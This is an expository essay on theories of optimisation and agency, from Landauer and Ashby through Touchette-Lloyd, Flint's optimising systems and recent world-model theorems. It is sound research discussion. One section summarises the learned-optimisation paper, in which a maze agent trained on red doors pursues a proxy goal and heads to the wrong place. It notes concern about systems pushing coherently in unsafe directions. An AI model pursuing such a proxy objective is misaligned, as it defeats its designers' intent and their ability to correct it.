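In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky links optimisation to entropy using the example of a switch that saves or destroys the world. The switch's unknown position carries one bit of entropy. Forcing it to the safe position removes that bit, and at least one bit must then appear elsewhere, for example in a photon of waste heat radiated into space.

The basic laws of physics never take two different states to the same state. Two possible starting positions of a switch can therefore lead to the same final position only if something else in the world ends up different. This is Landauer's principle. At temperature T, one bit of entropy corresponds to heat of kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could be enough to set more than 10²⁰ switches. The heat per switch doesn't depend on how much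 the switch affects.

Looking at the switch first does not save energy. Someone who reads the position and flips the switch only if necessary leaves it in a known position, but their memory now holds a random bit. Clearing that bit takes as much energy as forcing the switch would have taken.

Many people care about the switch, but nobody cares about the photon's exact state. Yudkowsky calls the score in bits the *negentropy*, or negative entropy, of a system relative to a preference ordering. Moving the switch from "destroyed" to "saved" raises this quantity by one bit, while total physical entropy stays the same or rises. A system can therefore keep improving relative to an ordering without breaking the second law. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* likewise notes that an optimiser, like a refrigerator, can lower the physical entropy of one part of the world but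 not of the whole.

Yudkowsky adds that if people's preferences did not separate the things they care about from everything else, the second law would rule out optimisation altogether. This is true only when the starting state is uncertain. If someone already knows that the switch is set to "destroyed", flipping it just exchanges the two positions, so Landauer's principle requires no increase in entropy elsewhere, yet the score still rises by one bit. Forcing the three greenhouse vents from unknown positions into the worst arrangement adds at least 3 bits of entropy to the surroundings but scores 0. The physical minimum therefore depends on how much uncertainty is removed, not on how much the outcome improves. It is also tiny, so tighter limits have to come from what the optimiser knows.

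### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), had looked for such limits half a century earlier. In his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he suggested that what people call intellectual power may be the power of *appropriate selection*, which means picking the right answer from many possible ones. On this view, a machine that did this reliably on hard problems would have intellectual power, whatever was inside it. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of hitting a small target in a large space. Ashby also thought that such selection has a limit, and Principia Cybernetica's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives that limit as the amount of information available.

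The law itself concerns a regulator that tries to keep some important quantity steady against disturbances. *Variety* means the number of different states a thing can take, or the logarithm of that number. Ashby's assumption is that if the regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the consequence as

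V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the results, the disturbances and the regulator's responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, all measured as logarithms. Suppose a greenhouse is exposed to eight kinds of weather (3 bits) and its controller has two responses (1 bit). One of the responses must be used for at least four kinds of weather, so there are at least four different results (2 bits). If thick walls reduce the eight kinds of weather to four distinct effects on the greenhouse, K is 1 bit and the minimum falls to two results.

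The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety". But varied responses aren't enough, because a controller with eight responses and no way to detect the weather will usually choose the wrong one. The inequality limits only the regulator's repertoire, so a separate result is needed to cover the information available to it.

### The value of looking

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved such a result. They gave a second proof, with clearer definitions, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Their theorem needs five quantities:

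- X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and X′ is its state afterwards.
- C is the action the controller takes.
- H(X) − H(X′) is the entropy the controller removes.
- I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between the state and the action. It equals H(X) − H(X|C), the average number of bits that someone who learns the action thereby learns about the starting state. For a controller that acts blind it is zero.
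- B is the most entropy that any one action, taken blind, could remove from any starting distribution.

The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

Each bit of information is thus worth at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind control could ever remove.

In a simple example, the wind leaves a vent open or shut with equal chance, and a motor can either reverse the vent or leave it alone. A blind controller removes no entropy, because reversing the vent every night only swaps the two equally likely states, so B is 0. A controller with a perfect sensor reverses the vent only when it is shut. It has one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, which is exactly the limit. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the vent ends up open nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has then removed 0.53 bits, which equals its information about the vent.

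A controller can waste the information it has. Suppose the wind already leaves the vent open nine nights in ten. A controller that relies on the same faulty sensor has 0.21 bits of information, but the vent still ends up open nine times in ten, so the controller removes no entropy. Information may also be unnecessary. If the motor is replaced with a spring that pulls the vent open from either position, B is 1 bit and the sensor adds nothing.

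The proof treats a controller that observes the system as a collection of blind controllers, one for each action. Whenever the controller takes a particular action, it behaves like a blind controller that always takes that action, applied only to the starting states that led to it. A blind controller can remove at most B bits from those states, so on average H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Not knowing which action was taken cannot reduce uncertainty, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the two inequalities and subtracting H(X′) from H(X) gives the theorem.

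Some systems can be controlled only with a continual supply of information, because uncertainty about their state otherwise grows. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems in which every available action stretches the range of possible states. If each action at least doubles the range, uncertainty grows by at least one bit per step under blind control, and a controller needs at least one bit of new information per step to prevent this. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous limit on physical entropy when a controller acts repeatedly. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions, and applies a related theory to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

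### From entropy to goals

Altair, Alfred Harwood and their colleagues have taken up the theorem because it also lets an observer infer that a system has information about its surroundings without examining the system's internals. If the system removes more entropy than any blind policy could, it must have such information.

*Proof Explained* illustrates this with a game. A computer picks one of 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player guesses it. If the guess is right, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit of entropy from any starting distribution. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, removing 2.17. This is 1.17 bits more than a blind player could remove, so the observer can conclude that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information. The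 player actually has 4, so this lower bound is correct but weak. The bound improves if the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, because the same player then removes all 4 bits of entropy and must have at least 3 bits of information.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from a fellowship with Altair, concerns a related result that Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970. The paper covers a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its environment and tries to minimise the entropy of an output. Both works describe the best regulators, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's inequality applies to any controller, however bad.

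All these results are limited because entropy does not depend on the ranking. Suppose the vent's motor has a third action that jams the vent shut from either position, and the gardener wants the vent open. Blind control can now remove the whole bit by jamming the vent, so B is 1. A controller that opens the vent every night also removes one bit, so the theorem no longer implies that it has any information. But it must have some, because it has to know when to reverse the vent and when to leave it alone.

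*Proof Explained* considers whether expected utility could replace entropy. A direct substitution fails because expected utility is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, and this average cannot exceed the utility of the best pair. If the blind policy can choose its starting state, it can get that pair every time. The limit then holds without the information term, so an observer cannot use it to infer anything about what a controller knows.

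In 2026 a research fellow working with Altair and Harwood found a better substitute. The new theorem uses KL divergence to measure how far the results are from a goal distribution, which fits Wentworth's description of optimising as making the world resemble a model. It compares a policy with the best policy that has less information and faces the same starting conditions. Apart from a correction term, the gap between them gives a minimum for the extra information. This comparison is right for the jammed vent, because a blind controller can't count jamming as a success.

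### One bit that unlocks many

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock, and guessed that the answer was one. He soon found a counterexample showing that there is no upper limit.

A simple version uses a greenhouse with 1,000 vents, which the wind sets at random overnight. In the morning an operator receives an order for a particular arrangement, enters it on a panel and presses one of two buttons. A coin toss has decided which button works. If the operator presses that one, the vents move as ordered; otherwise they stay where they were. A light then shows which button was right.

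Wentworth measures optimisation by how much the result reveals about the order the operator was given, if orders are random and the operator uses the best available strategy. This measures the range of outcomes the operator can choose between. An operator who knows the right button can produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements on demand, which is 1,000 bits. One who has to guess carries out the order half the time, which gives an average of 500 bits. One bit of observation therefore adds 500 bits of optimisation. With n vents it adds n/2 bits, so the gain has no upper limit.

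A longer password makes the effect larger. If the panel needs a 50-bit password and controls a million vents, an operator who guesses gets about a billionth of a bit, and one who knows the password gets a million bits. Here each bit of the password the operator knows roughly doubles the result. That isn't a general rule either, since with the single vent and its motor, one bit of observation raises the total from zero to one, and doubling zero still gives zero.

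The operator also has to know how the panel works, and somebody had to build it. This knowledge need not grow in step with the effect. A full list of which control moves which vent would take far more than 1,000 bits, but the rule "control 1 moves vent 1, and so on" is short. The objection does show that small pieces of information have large effects only where the world already contains something like a lock.

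### Why the theorem survives

Touchette and Lloyd limit the value of a bit of information to one bit, while Wentworth's example puts no limit on it. The two results are compatible because Touchette and Lloyd measure how much more predictable a policy makes the state, whereas Wentworth counts how many different orders the operator can carry out.

The difference is easiest to see if the wrong button shuts all the vents instead of leaving them alone. If the order is to open everything, the state to count is the position of the vents together with the identity of the right button, which the light reveals. Its entropy is 1,001 bits at first. After a guess, the light alone shows whether the vents are all open or all shut, so 1 bit remains. The same amount remains if the operator knows the right button. Knowing the button therefore removes no extra entropy, but it lets the operator obey all the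 orders instead of half of them.

| If the button is wrong | What one counts | Operator guesses | Operator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vents stay as the wind left them | Choice of outcomes | 500 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Vents stay as the wind left them | Entropy removed | 500 bits | 1,000 bits |
| All vents shut | Choice of outcomes | About 500 bits | 1,000 bits |
| All vents shut | Entropy removed | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

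The second row, where one bit of information removes 500 extra bits of entropy, is consistent with the theorem because B is a maximum over all starting distributions, as the 2004 paper makes explicit. One of these is a greenhouse in which the left button always works. A blind operator who always presses left would remove 1,000 bits there, so B is 1,000 and the theorem allows 1,001. *Proof Explained* warns that the inequality is false if one compares the two operators from the same start, as most people would expect to do. The claim that one bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy is therefore true only against a very generous standard for blind control, which in a world with locks already includes the luck of having the right key.

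### Bits lost over a distance

Wentworth also argued in 2022 that bits of optimisation can be lost but not gained over a distance. He measures optimisation here with a third quantity, the KL divergence between what happens with the optimiser and what would happen under some reference behaviour. "Distance" means steps along a chain of causes, in which the optimiser affects one thing, that thing affects the next, and each link works the same way with or without the optimiser.

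Suppose a controller is certain to send "open", while the reference distribution gives "open" and "shut" equal probability. The signal's divergence from the reference is 1 bit. If a faulty relay reverses the signal one time in ten, the next device receives "open" with probability 0.9, and the divergence falls to 0.53 bits. After a second relay with the same error rate, the probability is 0.82 and the divergence is 0.32 bits.

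The divergence can never rise from one step to the next. The joint divergence of two neighbouring steps equals the divergence at the first step, because the link between them adds no difference. It also equals the divergence at the second step plus an amount that is never negative, so the second divergence can't exceed the first. A reader pointed out that this is a textbook result, closely related to the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference is completely random at every step, the result implies that the order an optimiser creates fades along the chain.

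The result doesn't limit how large a distant effect can be. Somebody could start a process that transforms the world by sending a few lines of code to a remote server. If random typing had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing those lines, it also had at least that probability of producing the transformation.

The same rule applies to the panel. Compared with random orders and random button presses, a particular order and a particular button amount to 1,001 bits. Only 500 of these reach the vents when the operator guesses the button, and 1,000 do when the operator knows it. The observation therefore prevents the loss of 500 bits of optimisation rather than creating them.

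Like the score in bits, the limit depends on the baseline. Suppose an online game accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, so a player sends 36 million in an hour. If the baseline is random inputs, the player can't guarantee any event whose probability under that baseline was below 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a player who leaves the keyboard sends no inputs. If that is the baseline, even one key press has a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the law sets no limit on what the player can do.

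## Which physical systems count as optimisers

Measures of optimisation take the optimiser as given. If a high score were enough to make something an optimiser, some objects that seem very unlikely to be optimisers would qualify.

### Bottle caps, livers and refrigerators

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argues against any definition on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were missing or acted randomly. A bottle cap meets such a definition because water will probably stay in a capped bottle for a month, but would evaporate or spill without the cap. If the chance of the water staying in an open bottle is 1/64, the cap scores 6 bits of optimisation. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, thinks the cap is just a rigid object and the optimiser was whoever designed it.

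Filan admitted that the cap isn't a very compelling counterexample, because one can refuse to call something an optimiser when a simpler description is available, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. He therefore added a second counterexample, his liver, which is harder to describe. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. Under the definition he was criticising, his liver is therefore an excellent optimiser of his bank balance, though it seems more accurate to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins.

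One reader defended the definition by suggesting that it might pick out whatever lies downstream from an optimiser, since caps and livers are both products of optimisers. The reply was that the Earth's crust would then lie downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader suggested that the liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so health is a better candidate for what it optimises. This is sensible, but a medical scientist could go a step further back and name particular chemicals instead. Without some penalty for complicated descriptions, we end up saying that the liver optimises for doing exactly what it does.

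The definition also misses real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person freely does something that she would have done anyway. Suppose the greenhouse has a second controller that switches on only if the first one fails. The first controller runs all night, but the vents would have reached the same positions without it. The definition therefore gives it a score of zero, even though it alone moved the vents.

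Refrigerators are a problem for any definition that equates optimising with lowering entropy. By that definition, cooling a litre of water from 20 °C to 4 °C, which lowers the water's entropy by about 2.5 × 10²⁵ bits, is far more optimisation than picking the best of 32 legal chess moves, which accounts for 5 bits. A pond that freezes overnight would also count as an optimiser because it loses entropy, even though it has no mechanism at all.

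### Purpose as feedback

Some of these cases look different if we ask whether the system corrects its own errors. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used this test to decide which machines have purposes. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to wartime work on an anti-aircraft device that had to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

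They looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignored its internal structure. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, which excludes the bottle cap. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target passes this test. A clock fails because its hands are not moving towards a final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A gun also fails, since somebody can fire it at random.

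The torpedo has *negative feedback*, meaning that it uses signals from the target to measure how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error. If the corrections are too strong, a machine overshoots by more each time. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass, until the water spills. They accepted that some purposeful behaviour has no feedback once it has begun, as when a snake strikes at a frog too quickly to change course.

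A refrigerator with a thermostat passes the feedback test. The liver passes for certain substances in the blood but not for its owner's bank balance, because it receives no signal about the balance. A commenter on Filan's essay proposed a very similar test, in which an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two possible actions, and link what it senses to what it does in a way that tends to improve some quantity. The commenter was unsure whether bubbles in boiling water, which move towards lower pressure, pass this test. They pass only if we say that they had the "option" of moving somewhere else.

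The 1943 definition is weak because it relies on the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that this phrase made the definition vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. They also based the idea of purpose on a person's awareness of acting voluntarily, so it still depends on human psychology. Feedback does not, since an engineer can trace the signal in a torpedo without asking what anyone is aware of. But a test that requires feedback excludes the Outcome Pump, which has none.

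### Converging from many starting points

Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* also requires self-correction, but not a separate machine that does the correcting. It applies to a whole physical system, including both what drives the change and what changes. The system is an *optimising system* if it tends to move into a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way.

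His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates rise gradually towards 1.41421. If somebody changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back towards the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

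Not every first guess works, although Flint writes that it can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, −1.41421, and a guess of exactly 0 never changes, because the slope there is zero. Beyond about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the estimates grow without limit. These exceptions don't count against the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge, but someone still has to work out where that edge is.

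A ball in a valley is also an optimising system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if somebody nudges it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees.

A tree in a sealed plot also qualifies. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and can sprout a new trunk if somebody cuts it down. The bottle cap does not qualify, because the target set, in which all the water is in the bottle, is no smaller than the set of starting points from which the system reaches it. A drop outside the bottle won't go back in.

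Flint treats a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimising system, and the liver as a necessary part of it. He rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimises, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd answer that the liver is the optimiser, but it won't satisfy somebody who has several programs running on one computer and wants to know which to switch off.

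Flint does allow that some systems divide more neatly than others. He describes optimising systems on three scales:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- *Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part that it changes. A robot moving a vase divides clearly in this way, while a tree doesn't.
- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change would send the system just as reliably to a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else. No such change will send the ball to another part of the valley. A tree comes in between, because growing leaves of a new shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

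A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. The robot makes the ball's journey more robust to barriers, but one wrong bit in its memory may disable it or make it push the ball uphill.

### What convergence lets in and leaves out

Whether a system converges depends on how we describe it. Flint excludes a billiard table because if somebody moves a ball during play, the balls come to rest in different places. But if the target set is "all balls at rest, wherever they are", the table converges on it from almost any start, just as the tree reaches full size however its branches are arranged.

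Heat raises a similar difficulty. Flint excludes the universe as a whole, which is heading for maximum disorder, because nearly all possible configurations are disordered, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. The same reasoning would exclude the ball. As it settles, its energy turns into heat, and the atoms have far more possible arrangements when the ball is at rest in a slightly warmer valley than when it is still up the slope. The ball qualifies only if we count its positions and ignore the heat. Someone therefore has to choose what counts as a separate configuration, as with the score in bits.

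The definition also leaves out some good problem-solvers. A program can minimise (x − 3)² by algebra, setting the slope 2(x − 3) to zero and solving for x. It gets the exact answer, 3, in one step. If somebody overwrites that answer before the program prints it, the program prints the wrong value. We could count every problem the computer might receive as a starting point, but the program still couldn't recover from the interference.

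A critical review of Flint's essay makes two further points. First, the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that converges from everywhere in its basin will converge after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. This is correct, and it makes the definition the same as that of an *attractor* in dynamical systems theory, a resemblance Flint acknowledges. Second, the definition omits learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argues that if we worry about optimising systems in general, we must put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as AI, although they need very different remedies. Flint can reply that he meant his category to be wider than that of agents, but the reviewer is right that he doesn't explain what would make an optimising system an agent.

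### Movement up an ordering

A target set divides configurations into those inside it and those outside it. This is awkward for the person earning money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. Altair's *Order-theoretic optimization* avoids this problem by treating optimisation as movement up an ordering of states. It treats time as a second ordering, because the definition depends only on which of two moments came first. The definition therefore covers both discrete and continuous processes. Flint's target set is the special case where the ordering of states has only two levels.

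The bottle cap fails again, because the water stays at the same level of the ordering. But a candle passes if shorter candles rank higher. Almost any process passes under some ordering. If a process never returns to an earlier state, we can rank its states by when they occurred, and it will climb that ranking by definition. We can avoid this by fixing the ordering before we watch, or by requiring the system to climb the same ordering from many different starting states. The candle still passes, since candles of every length burn down.

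The argument for such a broad definition is that a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to apply to real systems. Flint's scale of retargetability is more useful for distinguishing a robot from a candle. Crossing two wires makes the greenhouse controller steer toward the worst arrangements as reliably as it had steered toward the best, but no comparably small change makes a candle burn longer.

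### Searching inside

Filan instead concluded from his bottle cap example that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that somebody could check a program's source code without running it. He worried that researchers training an AI might select a controller because it earns a high reward, without noticing that the controller is itself optimising for something that merely correlated with the reward. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

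*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone therefore does not make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not qualify because the search through possible tools was carried out by its designer and the cap itself runs no search.

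"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. An agent whose objective is to reach doors and one whose objective is to reach red things behave alike in these mazes, so observers who see only the training mazes can't tell them apart. If the doors in later mazes are blue and other objects are red, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

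Deep Blue and the program that approaches the square root step by step both count as optimisers on this definition. A refrigerator's thermostat doesn't, and neither does a plant, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as following rules that evolution selected in advance. Taken strictly, the definition also excludes natural selection, because the fitness it favours isn't written down anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues do treat evolution as an optimiser when they compare it with AI training, but they call this only an evocative analogy.

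The definition includes systems that do almost nothing, such as a program that picks the largest of three numbers and never shows anyone the result. More seriously, it may exclude dangerous systems. Hubinger and his co-authors say in a footnote that their main concern is systems that push coherently in an unsafe direction. They assume that internal search leads to this behaviour, but consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it. A system with no search but a very large number of effective reflexes might push in an unsafe direction just as strongly.

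The tests disagree even about simple devices:

| System and what it might optimise | Better result than if absent | Corrects its own errors | Converges from many starts | Searches internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap, water in the bottle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liver, its owner's bank balance | Yes | No | No clear answer | No |
| Refrigerator with a thermostat, cold food | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
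| Valley, ball at the bottom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Step-by-step program, square root of 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algebraic program, lowest point of a curve | Yes | No | No | No |

### Selection and control

Part of the disagreement comes from using "optimisation" for two activities, which Demski calls *selection* and *control*. A selection process can evaluate many candidates before choosing one, as a route planner does when it compares thousands of routes and recommends one. A control process takes actions that have real consequences and can't be undone, as a driver does when following a route or a thermostat does when regulating a room's temperature.

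The score in bits fits selection better than control. If a process draws 1,024 candidates at random and keeps the best, its score averages about 10.8 bits, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds about one more bit. The winner can be compared with the rejected candidates, but a controller produces no rejected candidates. Anyone scoring a controller has to work out what else might have happened, which brings back all the difficulties of choosing a baseline.

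Selection and control often occur together, but neither requires the other. Deep Blue selected among positions in its memory, then made a single move on the board that it couldn't take back. Training an AI is a selection process that may produce a controller, which may or may not select among plans itself. The 1943 paper is about control, while the 2019 definition requires selection inside the system, so a torpedo that simply turns towards its target meets the 1943 criterion but not the 2019 one.

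The distinction also makes the risk easier to describe. A selection process inside a computer affects nothing outside it until someone acts on the results or connects the process to something that does. For example, a route planner, however powerful, doesn't move a car unless a driver or a control system follows its route.

### Whether behaviour reveals structure

The choice between defining optimisers by behaviour and by structure would matter much less if any system that steered the world well enough had to contain a search, a goal and a model of its surroundings. *Agent structure problem* traces this idea in the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and to John Wentworth, who offered a bounty for progress on it. In its current version, the idea is that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

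Altair led a team working on the problem in 2024. His *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* explains that there was not yet a theorem, or even a mathematical conjecture, because nobody had specified exactly which objects the claim was about.

Readers of Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* looked for physical counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably changes things far away, but it leaves them in disorder, which is not a small target. A virus might steer a large population towards coughing, though it makes no plans. The commenter who suggested the virus added that one could object that a planner must have built it. That objection applies only to an engineered virus, so a common cold remains a reasonable counterexample unless the test also requires success in many kinds of environment.

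The hardest counterexample is a lookup table that lists what to do after every possible history of observations. For any agent with a finite lifetime and a finite set of possible observations, there is a table that behaves identically, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two, even though the table has no goal, model or search.

But such a table would be enormous. If a greenhouse controller gets one of eight readings every hour, a table for ten hours needs about 1.2 billion entries. A table for a hundred hours needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, while a thermostat's rule for the same period fits on one line. Somebody would also need to know the right responses to fill in the table well. The table would then be like the bottle cap, the product of an optimiser that no longer has to be present.

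So the conjecture probably needs a limit on a system's size relative to the number of situations it handles. This limit would rule out giant tables, but it wouldn't show that the remaining compact systems contain a search or a goal. They might instead contain thousands of clever rules of thumb.

### Models of the world in general agents

There is now a theorem about one part of the structure, the model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who can question a sufficiently general agent can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. They define a *world model* as an approximation to the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Others use the term for many other things, including systems that generate video, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous.

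The agent must accept goals, each of which is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a vent's motor is unreliable and opens the vent on 70% of attempts. An examiner gives the controller a goal that it can meet either by pressing button A and then having at most r successes in 20 attempts, or by pressing button B and then having more than r. An optimal controller must press the button for the likelier outcome. At r = 13 the chance of at most r successes is 39%, so it presses B. At r = 14 the chance is 58%, so it presses A. The examiner, who knows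 nothing about the motor, sees the choice change at 14 out of 20 and estimates the motor's reliability at 70%.

An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong place, so the estimate has an error. If p is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07. If the failure rate is 90%, the bound is a weak 0.20 at the same depth but falls to 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must reflect its environment accurately if it has some success at very long tasks. Rare events are an exception, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times larger than the probability of the event.

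The depth of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. An agent choosing between two actions to open a vent needs to know only which is more likely to work, not how likely either is to work.

The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The results are encouraging, but the environment was very small.

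The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing can break permanently. It also assumes that the agent always sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions. For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by coin toss has at least half the best chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing.

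The extension to hidden states has the odd consequence that an optimal agent must reflect the environment's probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After pressing the first button, it can do as well as possible by moving at random for as long as necessary. He expects that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

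The 2025 theorem by Richens and his co-authors makes a stronger claim about models than Ashby and Conant's result about regulators. Richens and his co-authors object that the older theorem shows only that the best regulator, under strong assumptions, responds to each state in a fixed way, which Ashby and Conant then call a model. Even a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as having one. The 2025 theorem yields numbers that somebody could use to simulate the environment.

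Those numbers are in the agent's policy, but the theorem does not establish whether the agent uses them to plan. The theorem also applies to a lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history. If such a table met the required success rate, the examiner could recover the same probabilities by questioning it in the same way, even though the table only looks up answers. The theorem also covers only systems that accept new goals, so the examiner could not question a tree, or a torpedo built to pursue one kind of target, in this way.

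## Inferring a goal from behaviour

An examiner who gives a system its goals already knows how to rank the outcomes, and every measure of optimisation so far assumes the same knowledge. An observer of an unfamiliar system usually has only its behaviour to go on. The observer can't simply assume that the system was aiming at whatever it achieved, because by that reasoning everything has a goal.

### Goals chosen afterwards

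Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails, one of 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible sequences. If an observer afterwards ranks that sequence above all the others, the coin scores 30 bits of optimisation power for hitting a one-in-a-billion target. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows that a mind didn't want exactly that sequence.

His answer is a version of Occam's razor based on message length. Someone sending a full record of events may start by describing what some mind wants and how powerful it is, but this is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the record by more than the length of the description. In the coin example, the plain record takes 30 bits, and naming the sequence that the supposed mind wanted also takes 30 bits, so describing the mind only makes the message longer.

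The greenhouse record, by contrast, becomes shorter when it is explained by an optimiser. Recording three vents over thirty nights takes 90 bits. Suppose it takes 20 bits to explain that something holds the first two vents in its preferred positions, and 2 more to name those positions. Each night then takes only 1 bit, for the vent that the wind still moves, so the whole message takes 52 bits. After 11 nights, the explanation has saved as many bits as it takes to state. Yudkowsky describes this as a budget. An observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to infer its target and some to infer its power, and whatever else the hypothesis predicts is "epistemic profit".

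But the sender could also save those bits by writing that the first two vents are always open, without mentioning what anything favours. Yudkowsky's own example is a coin that always lands heads, which we can describe without adding that it *wants* to land heads. He therefore adds a second condition, that there is no better description that doesn't mention optimisation.

Describing a system by its goal works better than listing its steps when disturbances make the steps hard to predict but leave the result predictable. Suppose a controller keeps a greenhouse at 20 °C. If a visitor jams a vent, it lowers a blind, and if somebody lights a stove, it starts a fan. A list of its movements gets longer with every new disturbance, while the description "it keeps the greenhouse at 20 °C" stays the same length.

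Without such a restriction, having a goal means very little. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that everything has a utility function if trivial ones count, including a table, whose utility function is satisfied as long as it remains a table.

### The intentional stance

Yudkowsky presents his test as a way to decide when to take the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the *physical stance*, which predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. (Dennett also described a design stance, which predicts from what a thing is built to do.) Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps to predict it, even if we don't yet know what is going on inside it.

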